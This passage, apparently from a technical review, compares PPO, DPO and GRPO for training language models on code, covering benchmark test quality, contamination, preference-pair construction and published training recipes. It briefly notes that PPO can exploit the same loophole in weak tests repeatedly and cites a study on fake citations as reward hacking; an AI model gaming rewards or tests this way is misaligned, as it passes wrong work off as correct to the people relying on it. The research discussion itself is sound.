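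In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles in a made-up programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nothing in 128 attempts. GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress because no attempt succeeded. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%.

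Sun, Cao and colleagues first trained the model with partial credit, then switched to pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then it improved suddenly and eventually solved the whole test set. This clearly contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond what the starting model can do in practice. However, the study covers one synthetic family of problems in detail, and the gains transferred poorly to problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

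*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. It added guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit. This fits Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that learning from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) evaluates coding agents on 270 held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix issues in real software projects. GRPO with a reward for correctness raised pass@1 from 35.2% to 39.6% and pass@8 from 51.1% to 56.7%, the only two values of $k$ measured. Eight attempts are too few to test a claim about hundreds of attempts, though few users would pay for that many.

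None of these experiments shows whether DPO narrows the range of a model's outputs more or less than PPO does. Such narrowing also cannot explain why PPO beat DPO on CodeContests, because 10@1k allows 1,000 attempts and so favours models that produce a wide range of solutions.

### Wrong programs that pass

A program can pass every test in a benchmark and still be wrong, so HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add edge-case tests to the problems in HumanEval and MBPP. One base model in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) scored 88.4% on HumanEval and 84.1% on HumanEval+, so about seven of the 145 programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Its score fell from 82.5% on MBPP to 70.9% on MBPP+, a loss of about one passing program in seven.

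Weak tests can hide the effect of training. After training with a reward for format alone, one model still scored 88.4% on HumanEval, but its HumanEval+ score dropped to 81.1%.

The choice between HumanEval and HumanEval+ can also change which method wins. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared its DPO method with published results from *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024), which trained on tested programs with DPO and with KTO. On the base model StarCoder2-7B, CodeDPO scored higher than PLUM on HumanEval (48.2% to 46.3%) but lower on HumanEval+ (34.2% to 39.6%).

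A nearly correct program can pass weak tests, and the risk of this grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing such a program, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Yue and colleagues argue that pass@k is more trustworthy for code than for maths because guesswork almost never passes all the tests for a problem, but scores at large $k$ still need especially thorough tests.

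*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that any evaluation by execution depends heavily on test quality. Training on test results does too. Suppose that 5% of the programs a model writes for a problem are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass the tests. Then about 29% of the rewarded programs are wrong, as are about 29% of the preferred programs in DPO's pairs. PPO may suffer more because it keeps sampling and can find the same loophole repeatedly. Xu and colleagues call feedback from tests "nearly perfect", which is fair compared with a learned reward model but less so for hard problems with few tests.

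### Problems the model has already seen

Solutions to popular benchmarks are widely available online, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. LiveCodeBench records when each problem appeared, so researchers can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. Yue and colleagues used 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

This protection expires as models are trained on newer data. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trains on the 880 LiveCodeBench problems released up to 4 January 2025, a range that covers the test period Yue and colleagues used, and tests on 175 later problems released up to April 2025. Pretraining data from 2026 could include all 175.

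Contamination is a smaller problem when PPO and DPO start from the same model, since both start with the same memorised solutions. It can still distort the result if one method leads the model to reproduce more of them. Newly written problems avoid this, as do invented languages like the one in the puzzle experiment.

A benchmark is also useless for comparing two methods if both score near the top or near zero. HumanEval leaves little room for improvement, even for small models. With 164 problems, a score of 85% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, as large as many reported gains. The model that scored 88.4% on HumanEval scored only 29.7% on LiveCodeBench, which leaves much more room for improvement.

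SWE-bench still showed differences between training methods in October 2026, at least for the model in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. That model's best pass@1 was 43.0% on the held-out Verified problems and 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of 731 problems. The strongest models of late 2026 are far better programmers, so these figures don't show that either benchmark can still rank them. Comparing PPO with DPO doesn't require that, as long as the benchmark is hard enough for the model being trained.

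### Turning test results into pairs

Dialogue labels usually come as preference pairs, which DPO can use directly, while PPO first needs a reward model. For code, PPO can use the test result as its reward, but researchers must turn the results into pairs before DPO can use them, and every choice they make in doing so can affect the outcome.

| | DPO on CodeContests | Iterative DPO on APPS | PLUM | CodeDPO |
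|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of programs | The dataset | The model itself | The model itself | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
| Samples per problem | None | 5 | 20 or 50 | 15 |
| Source of labels | The dataset | The dataset's tests | Tests written by GPT-4 | Tests written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
| No correct sample | Does not arise | Use a dataset solution | Drop the problem | Rank the programs anyway |
| Loss | DPO | DPO | DPO or KTO | DPO plus an SFT term |

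The source of the programs matters because DPO learns poorly from text its model would rarely write. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested this with KTO, a reward-free method that uses single labelled responses. Across four models, training on the model's own programs gave average scores 0.2 to 3.9 points higher than training on programs from other models. When they made negatives by inserting errors into the model's own correct programs, all four models scored lower than before training, perhaps because they learned to avoid mistakes they would never have made.

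On hard problems, the model often generates no correct program to pair with its failed ones. For these problems in APPS, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset instead, which reintroduced, on the hardest problems, the distribution shift that iterative DPO was meant to avoid. PLUM drops such problems, which avoids the shift but means the model learns nothing from them. KTO could train on the failed programs alone because it doesn't require pairs.

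Results also depend on which incorrect programs are used as negatives. PLUM removes programs that cannot run, then pairs the remaining incorrect programs at random with correct ones. When Zhang, Diao and colleagues used only programs that could not run as negatives, the results were usually worse and sometimes fell below the starting model's. Programs that cannot run are easy to tell from working ones, so these pairs teach the model little about logic.

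Pairing also discards information. A program that fails one test out of 20 and a program that fails them all can both serve as the dispreferred response, and the pair does not record the difference. It also does not show which line caused the failure. *Focused-DPO* (2025) tries to address this by concentrating training on error-prone points in a program. PPO's pass/fail reward also ignores how many tests a program fails, although its critic can help locate the error.

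When a dataset has no tests, they have to be written. PLUM used GPT-4 to write both tests and a reference solution, and kept the tests only if the solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% were kept, depending on the source of the problems.

CodeDPO instead has one model write 15 programs and a set of tests for each problem, and assumes that good programs and good tests will agree with each other. Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program's score becomes

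$$\text{new score} = (1-d)\times\text{old score} + d \times \text{sum of the scores of the tests it passes}$$

and a test's score changes in the same way, using the programs that pass it. Suppose programs A and B both pass tests 1 and 2, while program C passes only tests 3 and 4. Counting passed tests gives a three-way tie. With $d = 0.5$, all three programs score 1.5 after one round, but tests 1 and 2 now score 1.5 and tests 3 and 4 score 1. After the second round, A and B have 2.25 and C has 1.75.

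On HumanEval, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' true correctness, compared with 0.77 for the number of tests passed. The method can still fail when most of the programs and tests share a mistake, which is quite possible when one model wrote them all.

Accurate labels are worth the effort. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on their pairs of programs, which raised its HumanEval score from 31.5% to 42.1%. When they picked the two programs in each pair at random, training lowered the score from 31.5% to 21.3%.

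### Later results with DPO

DPO has improved many code models since the CodeContests failure. The PLUM experiments are especially useful because they compare DPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which ignores incorrect programs. The table shows average pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP and their stronger versions after training on problems from one instruction dataset.

| Model | Before | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO |
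|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.8% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 71.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8% | 71.7% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9% | 58.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% |

(The paper prints 77.4% for DPO on DeepSeek-Coder, but its four scores average 74.9%.)

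DPO improved five of the six models and beat rejection sampling on all six, though by only 0.1 points on Magicoder-DS. Its average gain over the starting models was about 1.9 points. Learning from wrong programs seems to help, but KTO beat DPO on five models, possibly because KTO used every sampled program while DPO used only selected pairs.

The gains also appeared on harder problems. On a LeetCode benchmark, one round of DPO raised CodeQwen's score from 33.9% to 36.7%, and iterative DPO raised it to 37.2%. Magicoder-DS rose from 19.4% to 22.2% and then 23.3%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 180 problems, so iterative DPO solved only one or two more problems per model than a single round did.

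CodeDPO reports larger improvements. The score of an SFT version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 73.2% to 83.5% on HumanEval and from 68.3% to 76.2% on HumanEval+. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 10.7% to 16.3% on medium problems but stayed below 1% on hard ones.

Much of CodeDPO's gain may come from imitating a stronger model, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote the training programs and the loss includes an SFT term. In the 1.3-billion-parameter experiment, fine-tuning on only the best programs raised the HumanEval score from 31.5% to 39.0%. DPO reached 42.1%, which is about five more problems solved. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that CodeDPO can match advanced online reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that they did not compare the two thoroughly.

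*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) paired passing programs with failing ones and trained with ordinary DPO. The resulting model beat Target-DPO, a specialised variant of DPO, on six of seven measures. Target-DPO used its own dataset of 59,000 pairs, so the difference could be due to the data as easily as the loss.

### Is the 0% result about DPO?

The 0% on CodeContests is much better evidence about one DPO recipe than about DPO in general. The loss had no SFT term to keep the correct program's probability from falling. Programs by different people also differ in many ways unrelated to correctness, such as variable names and layout, so the model may learn style as much as logic from a pair.

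Xu and colleagues' own results suggest that a near-zero score can come from the set-up. On APPS, DPO with a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama averaged 0.24% within five attempts when the reference policy was the pretrained model, and 12.8% when it was the SFT model. The same change raised PPO's score only from 13.8% to 15.1%. DPO was far more sensitive to the choice of reference policy in this test, which is a disadvantage for developers, but its 12.8% score shows that it can produce working programs.

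The 12.8% score avoids a collapse but doesn't show that the model learned from preference training, since the SFT model scored roughly the same without it. PPO improved on the SFT score. On the CodeContests test set, iterative DPO scored only 3.2%, against 15.2% for the SFT model, even though it trained on new programs. The small number of samples may explain some of this, but no experiment has confirmed it.

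The later successes rule out the general claim that DPO fails at code generation, but they don't show whether a well-built DPO recipe could come close to PPO on competition problems. Most involve models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer and fairly easy problems, and neither PLUM nor CodeDPO includes a PPO run on the same tests. None of these studies repeats the CodeContests experiment with better preference pairs.

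## What developers' own training choices show

Developers who release models want the best results, so people often cite these developers' training choices as evidence in the debate over PPO and DPO. This evidence is observational, and a developer's base model, data and budget can also affect which method it chooses.

### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with SFT, then used PPO to bring its answers closer to what labellers preferred. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, so no program could have checked most of the answers. PPO made the model worse on some standard language tests, but the team reversed most of the decline by mixing in updates on pretraining text.

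Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds of SFT and DPO. In each round, a reward model picked the best of several sampled responses for SFT, and the model was then trained with DPO on recent preference pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, added a third training stage in Tülu 3 (2024). SFT taught general skills, DPO improved the answers using preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then trained the model on maths problems and instructions for which a program can check the responses. This last stage still used PPO with a critic. The institute kept the same order of stages for its next model, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes consistent gains from the last stage at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

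DeepSeek-R1 (2025) had no DPO stage. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a small set of worked reasoning examples, then used GRPO on maths, code and other problems with checkable answers. A second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples broadened the model's skills. A final stage of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Later developers combined these methods in different ways. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and a variant of GRPO. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project that first used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to improve reasoning and instruction following, then DPO to improve truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty. *Mellum2 Technical Report*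 (2026) describes a model with no preference stage. Every training prompt had an answer that a program could check, so the developers avoided a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the updates.

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, PPO with a learned reward model |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, PPO on checkable tasks |
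| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, GRPO on checkable tasks, SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable and general tasks |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, GRPO variant on checkable tasks and chat |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | SFT, GRPO variant on checkable tasks |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, DPO |

### Is there a standard division of labour?

Developers are often said to use DPO for general preferences and reinforcement learning without a critic for checkable tasks. Apertus 1.5 fits this division well, and Olmo 3 fits it roughly. Lambert lists more models from 2025 with a DPO-type stage, including Hugging Face's SmolLM3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. He describes LFM2 as trained with DPO first, then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

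There are plenty of exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 also used reinforcement learning for general preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used it to improve open-ended quality, with a public reward model scoring fresh responses, but left out prompts with complex instructions because the reward model could not judge them reliably. In Olmo 3's Think models, about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, and a language model scored the responses.

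The DPO stage in Olmo 3 Think was meant to teach better reasoning and had little to do with human preferences. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and the dispreferred ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Apertus 1.5 8B was trained with online DPO, in which a language model scored 12 newly generated responses per prompt. A count of models "trained with DPO" therefore includes some very different procedures.

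The order of stages isn't settled either. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained with distillation from another model, then DPO, two runs of reinforcement learning, more SFT and a third run of reinforcement learning.

### Olmo 3 with and without each stage

The most useful evidence in these reports comes from developers who left out a stage and measured the result. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, starting once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model. The first column of scores is an average over ten benchmarks, and the next four columns show scores for individual benchmarks from that set. AIME is a maths competition.

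| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 88.2 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 91.4 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 89.9 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did slightly better on average than reinforcement learning alone, and the two together did best. On code, DPO alone beat reinforcement learning alone by 4.4 points on LiveCodeBench and 3.5 on HumanEval+. Adding reinforcement learning after DPO lowered both scores, even though the reinforcement learning rewards included test results on programming problems. DPO's results on these two benchmarks contrast sharply with its 0% score on CodeContests.

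However, DPO used responses from a much stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same ten benchmarks, about 13 points above the SFT model. Those responses gave the model examples of better reasoning, while reinforcement learning had to find improvements among the model's own attempts. Because the two stages had different information, comparing them can't rank the DPO loss against GRPO.

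Each score also comes from a single run. The variation that Ettinger and colleagues measured between repeated evaluations implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 points for a ten-benchmark average. Evaluation noise therefore probably doesn't explain the 0.8-point gap between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone, but nobody measured how much the gap would change with a new training seed.

Another ablation compared DPO with further SFT on the preferred responses alone. SFT cut an earlier checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. This counts against a simple reading of Pan and colleagues' result, in which DPO works mostly by imitating good responses. Here, the improvement depended on contrasting them with bad ones. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it didn't just make the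 model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

### The same stage in different models

How much a training stage helped varied a lot, even within the Olmo 3 family. The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 67.8, 75.1, 75.2 | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 75.8, 81.9, 83.5 | 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 |
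| Instruct 7B | 20.0, 18.8, 29.5 | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 35.4, 49.6, 54.7 | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 |

DPO improved the chat score of all four models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it in three of them. When the team continued the 32B Think run for another three weeks, the model's AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1, its level before DPO. The extra training raised its score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1.

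On code, it is much harder to say which stage mattered more. Nearly all of the 7B Think model's improvement came from DPO, while all of the 7B Instruct model's came from reinforcement learning. A developer who had trained only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Xu, Turki and colleagues report scores by stage for Apertus 1.5 on development and held-out benchmarks. They used the development benchmarks to guide decisions and didn't consult the held-out ones when choosing checkpoints. The table gives the change in average score, in points.

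| Stage added | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B, development | 70B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +2.0 | +2.0 | +3.1 | +2.5 |
| DPO | +5.5 | +2.4 | +5.9 | +0.7 |

DPO looks far better than reinforcement learning on the development benchmarks, but not on the held-out ones. The simpler explanation is that the held-out group has no tests of chat, safety or tool use, where DPO brought some of its largest gains, but the team may also have tuned DPO to suit the development benchmarks. The 8B model was also still improving when its reinforcement learning run ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

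Here too, the division between preferences and checkable tasks is not clear-cut. On MATH, reinforcement learning added 4.5 points at 8B and 7.8 at 70B. DPO then added another 4.9 and 7.0, even though its labels came from a language model's ratings and not from checking answers. On HumanEval, DPO lowered the score by about 3 points at both sizes.

The gain measured at each stage also depends on the order of the stages. In the Olmo 3 ablation, reinforcement learning added 4.8 points on AIME 2025 when it followed SFT, but only 1.5 when it followed DPO. If Apertus had run DPO first, the gain measured at each stage might have been different.

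### Reasons for a choice besides quality

An obvious reason to choose DPO is that it needs less compute. Ettinger and colleagues report that a set of DPO runs for the 32B model took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The three-week extension of reinforcement learning used 224 GPUs, or about a hundred times as many GPU hours as one DPO run. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning went on generating responses. A small team could sensibly choose DPO even if it knew reinforcement learning would give a slightly better model.

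Engineering problems can also affect which training methods developers use. The Apertus project left tool-use prompts out of reinforcement learning because its tool servers were too slow. It also trained the 8B model with a final stage called SDPO, which uses a judge's written feedback to bring responses closer to the project's published principles. The project skipped this stage for the 70B release because early runs had made the model worse at maths. After the release, Xu, Turki and colleagues traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings, and SDPO training was stable once they fixed them. Without that explanation, an outsider might have concluded that SDPO doesn't work on large models.

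Developers rarely publish failures in this much detail. When a report describes only the final recipe, readers can't tell whether the team tested the alternatives properly, tested them badly or never tried them.

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come from the Allen Institute, and Apertus 1.5 took its DPO prompts from Olmo 3's data, so the four recipes are not independent. All four models may have a DPO stage because developers reused one successful recipe.

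Closed models offer even less evidence, because outsiders see only the finished product. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests how each training stage affects invented references, and uses Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 because their developers released a checkpoint after every stage.

### PPO's products and DPO's open models

A developer's choice of PPO is evidence that PPO is better than DPO only if the developer would have been less likely to choose it otherwise. OpenAI released ChatGPT before DPO existed, so its original choice isn't evidence of which method is better. This weakens the argument, made by some people in 2024, that PPO must be better because ChatGPT and Claude used it.

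A later decision to keep PPO is slightly more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with a working PPO pipeline would keep it 90% of the time if PPO were better and 70% of the time even if it were not, because switching takes work. The company's decision to keep PPO should then raise a reader's probability that PPO is better from 50% to only 56%. Other companies that keep PPO would each add less evidence than this if they share staff and ideas with the first.

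People in industry also made stronger claims in private. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* from 2024, Lambert recalls hearing off the record that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", with no benchmarks named. The study by Ivison and colleagues, which Lambert co-wrote, was partly intended to check this and found a much smaller lead for PPO. Industry teams may have had better reward models or tuned more carefully, but their claims can't be checked without a testbed.

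Developers have since moved away from the form of PPO used in 2022, which further weakens the argument from adoption. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no critic and no KL penalty, and its code and maths rewards don't come from a learned reward model. The spread of GRPO, which also has no critic, isn't proof that PPO's critic was a mistake, since developers may equally have chosen GRPO to avoid training another large network.

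DPO's popularity among open models is also weak evidence that it works better, because few open groups may have had PPO working. Lambert wrote in the same post that friends in the field considered the open tools for large-scale preference training largely broken. He worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and now hypothesises that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better ones. This fits the Olmo 3 ablation, where DPO was useful but reinforcement learning still improved the average score.

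Meta's choice of DPO for Llama 3 is the strongest evidence for DPO among these choices. Meta had the money and engineers to run PPO, tried it, and still preferred DPO. But the Llama 3 report gives no scores for the comparison and doesn't describe how well the team tuned PPO, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the preference was due to better output and how much to lower compute use.
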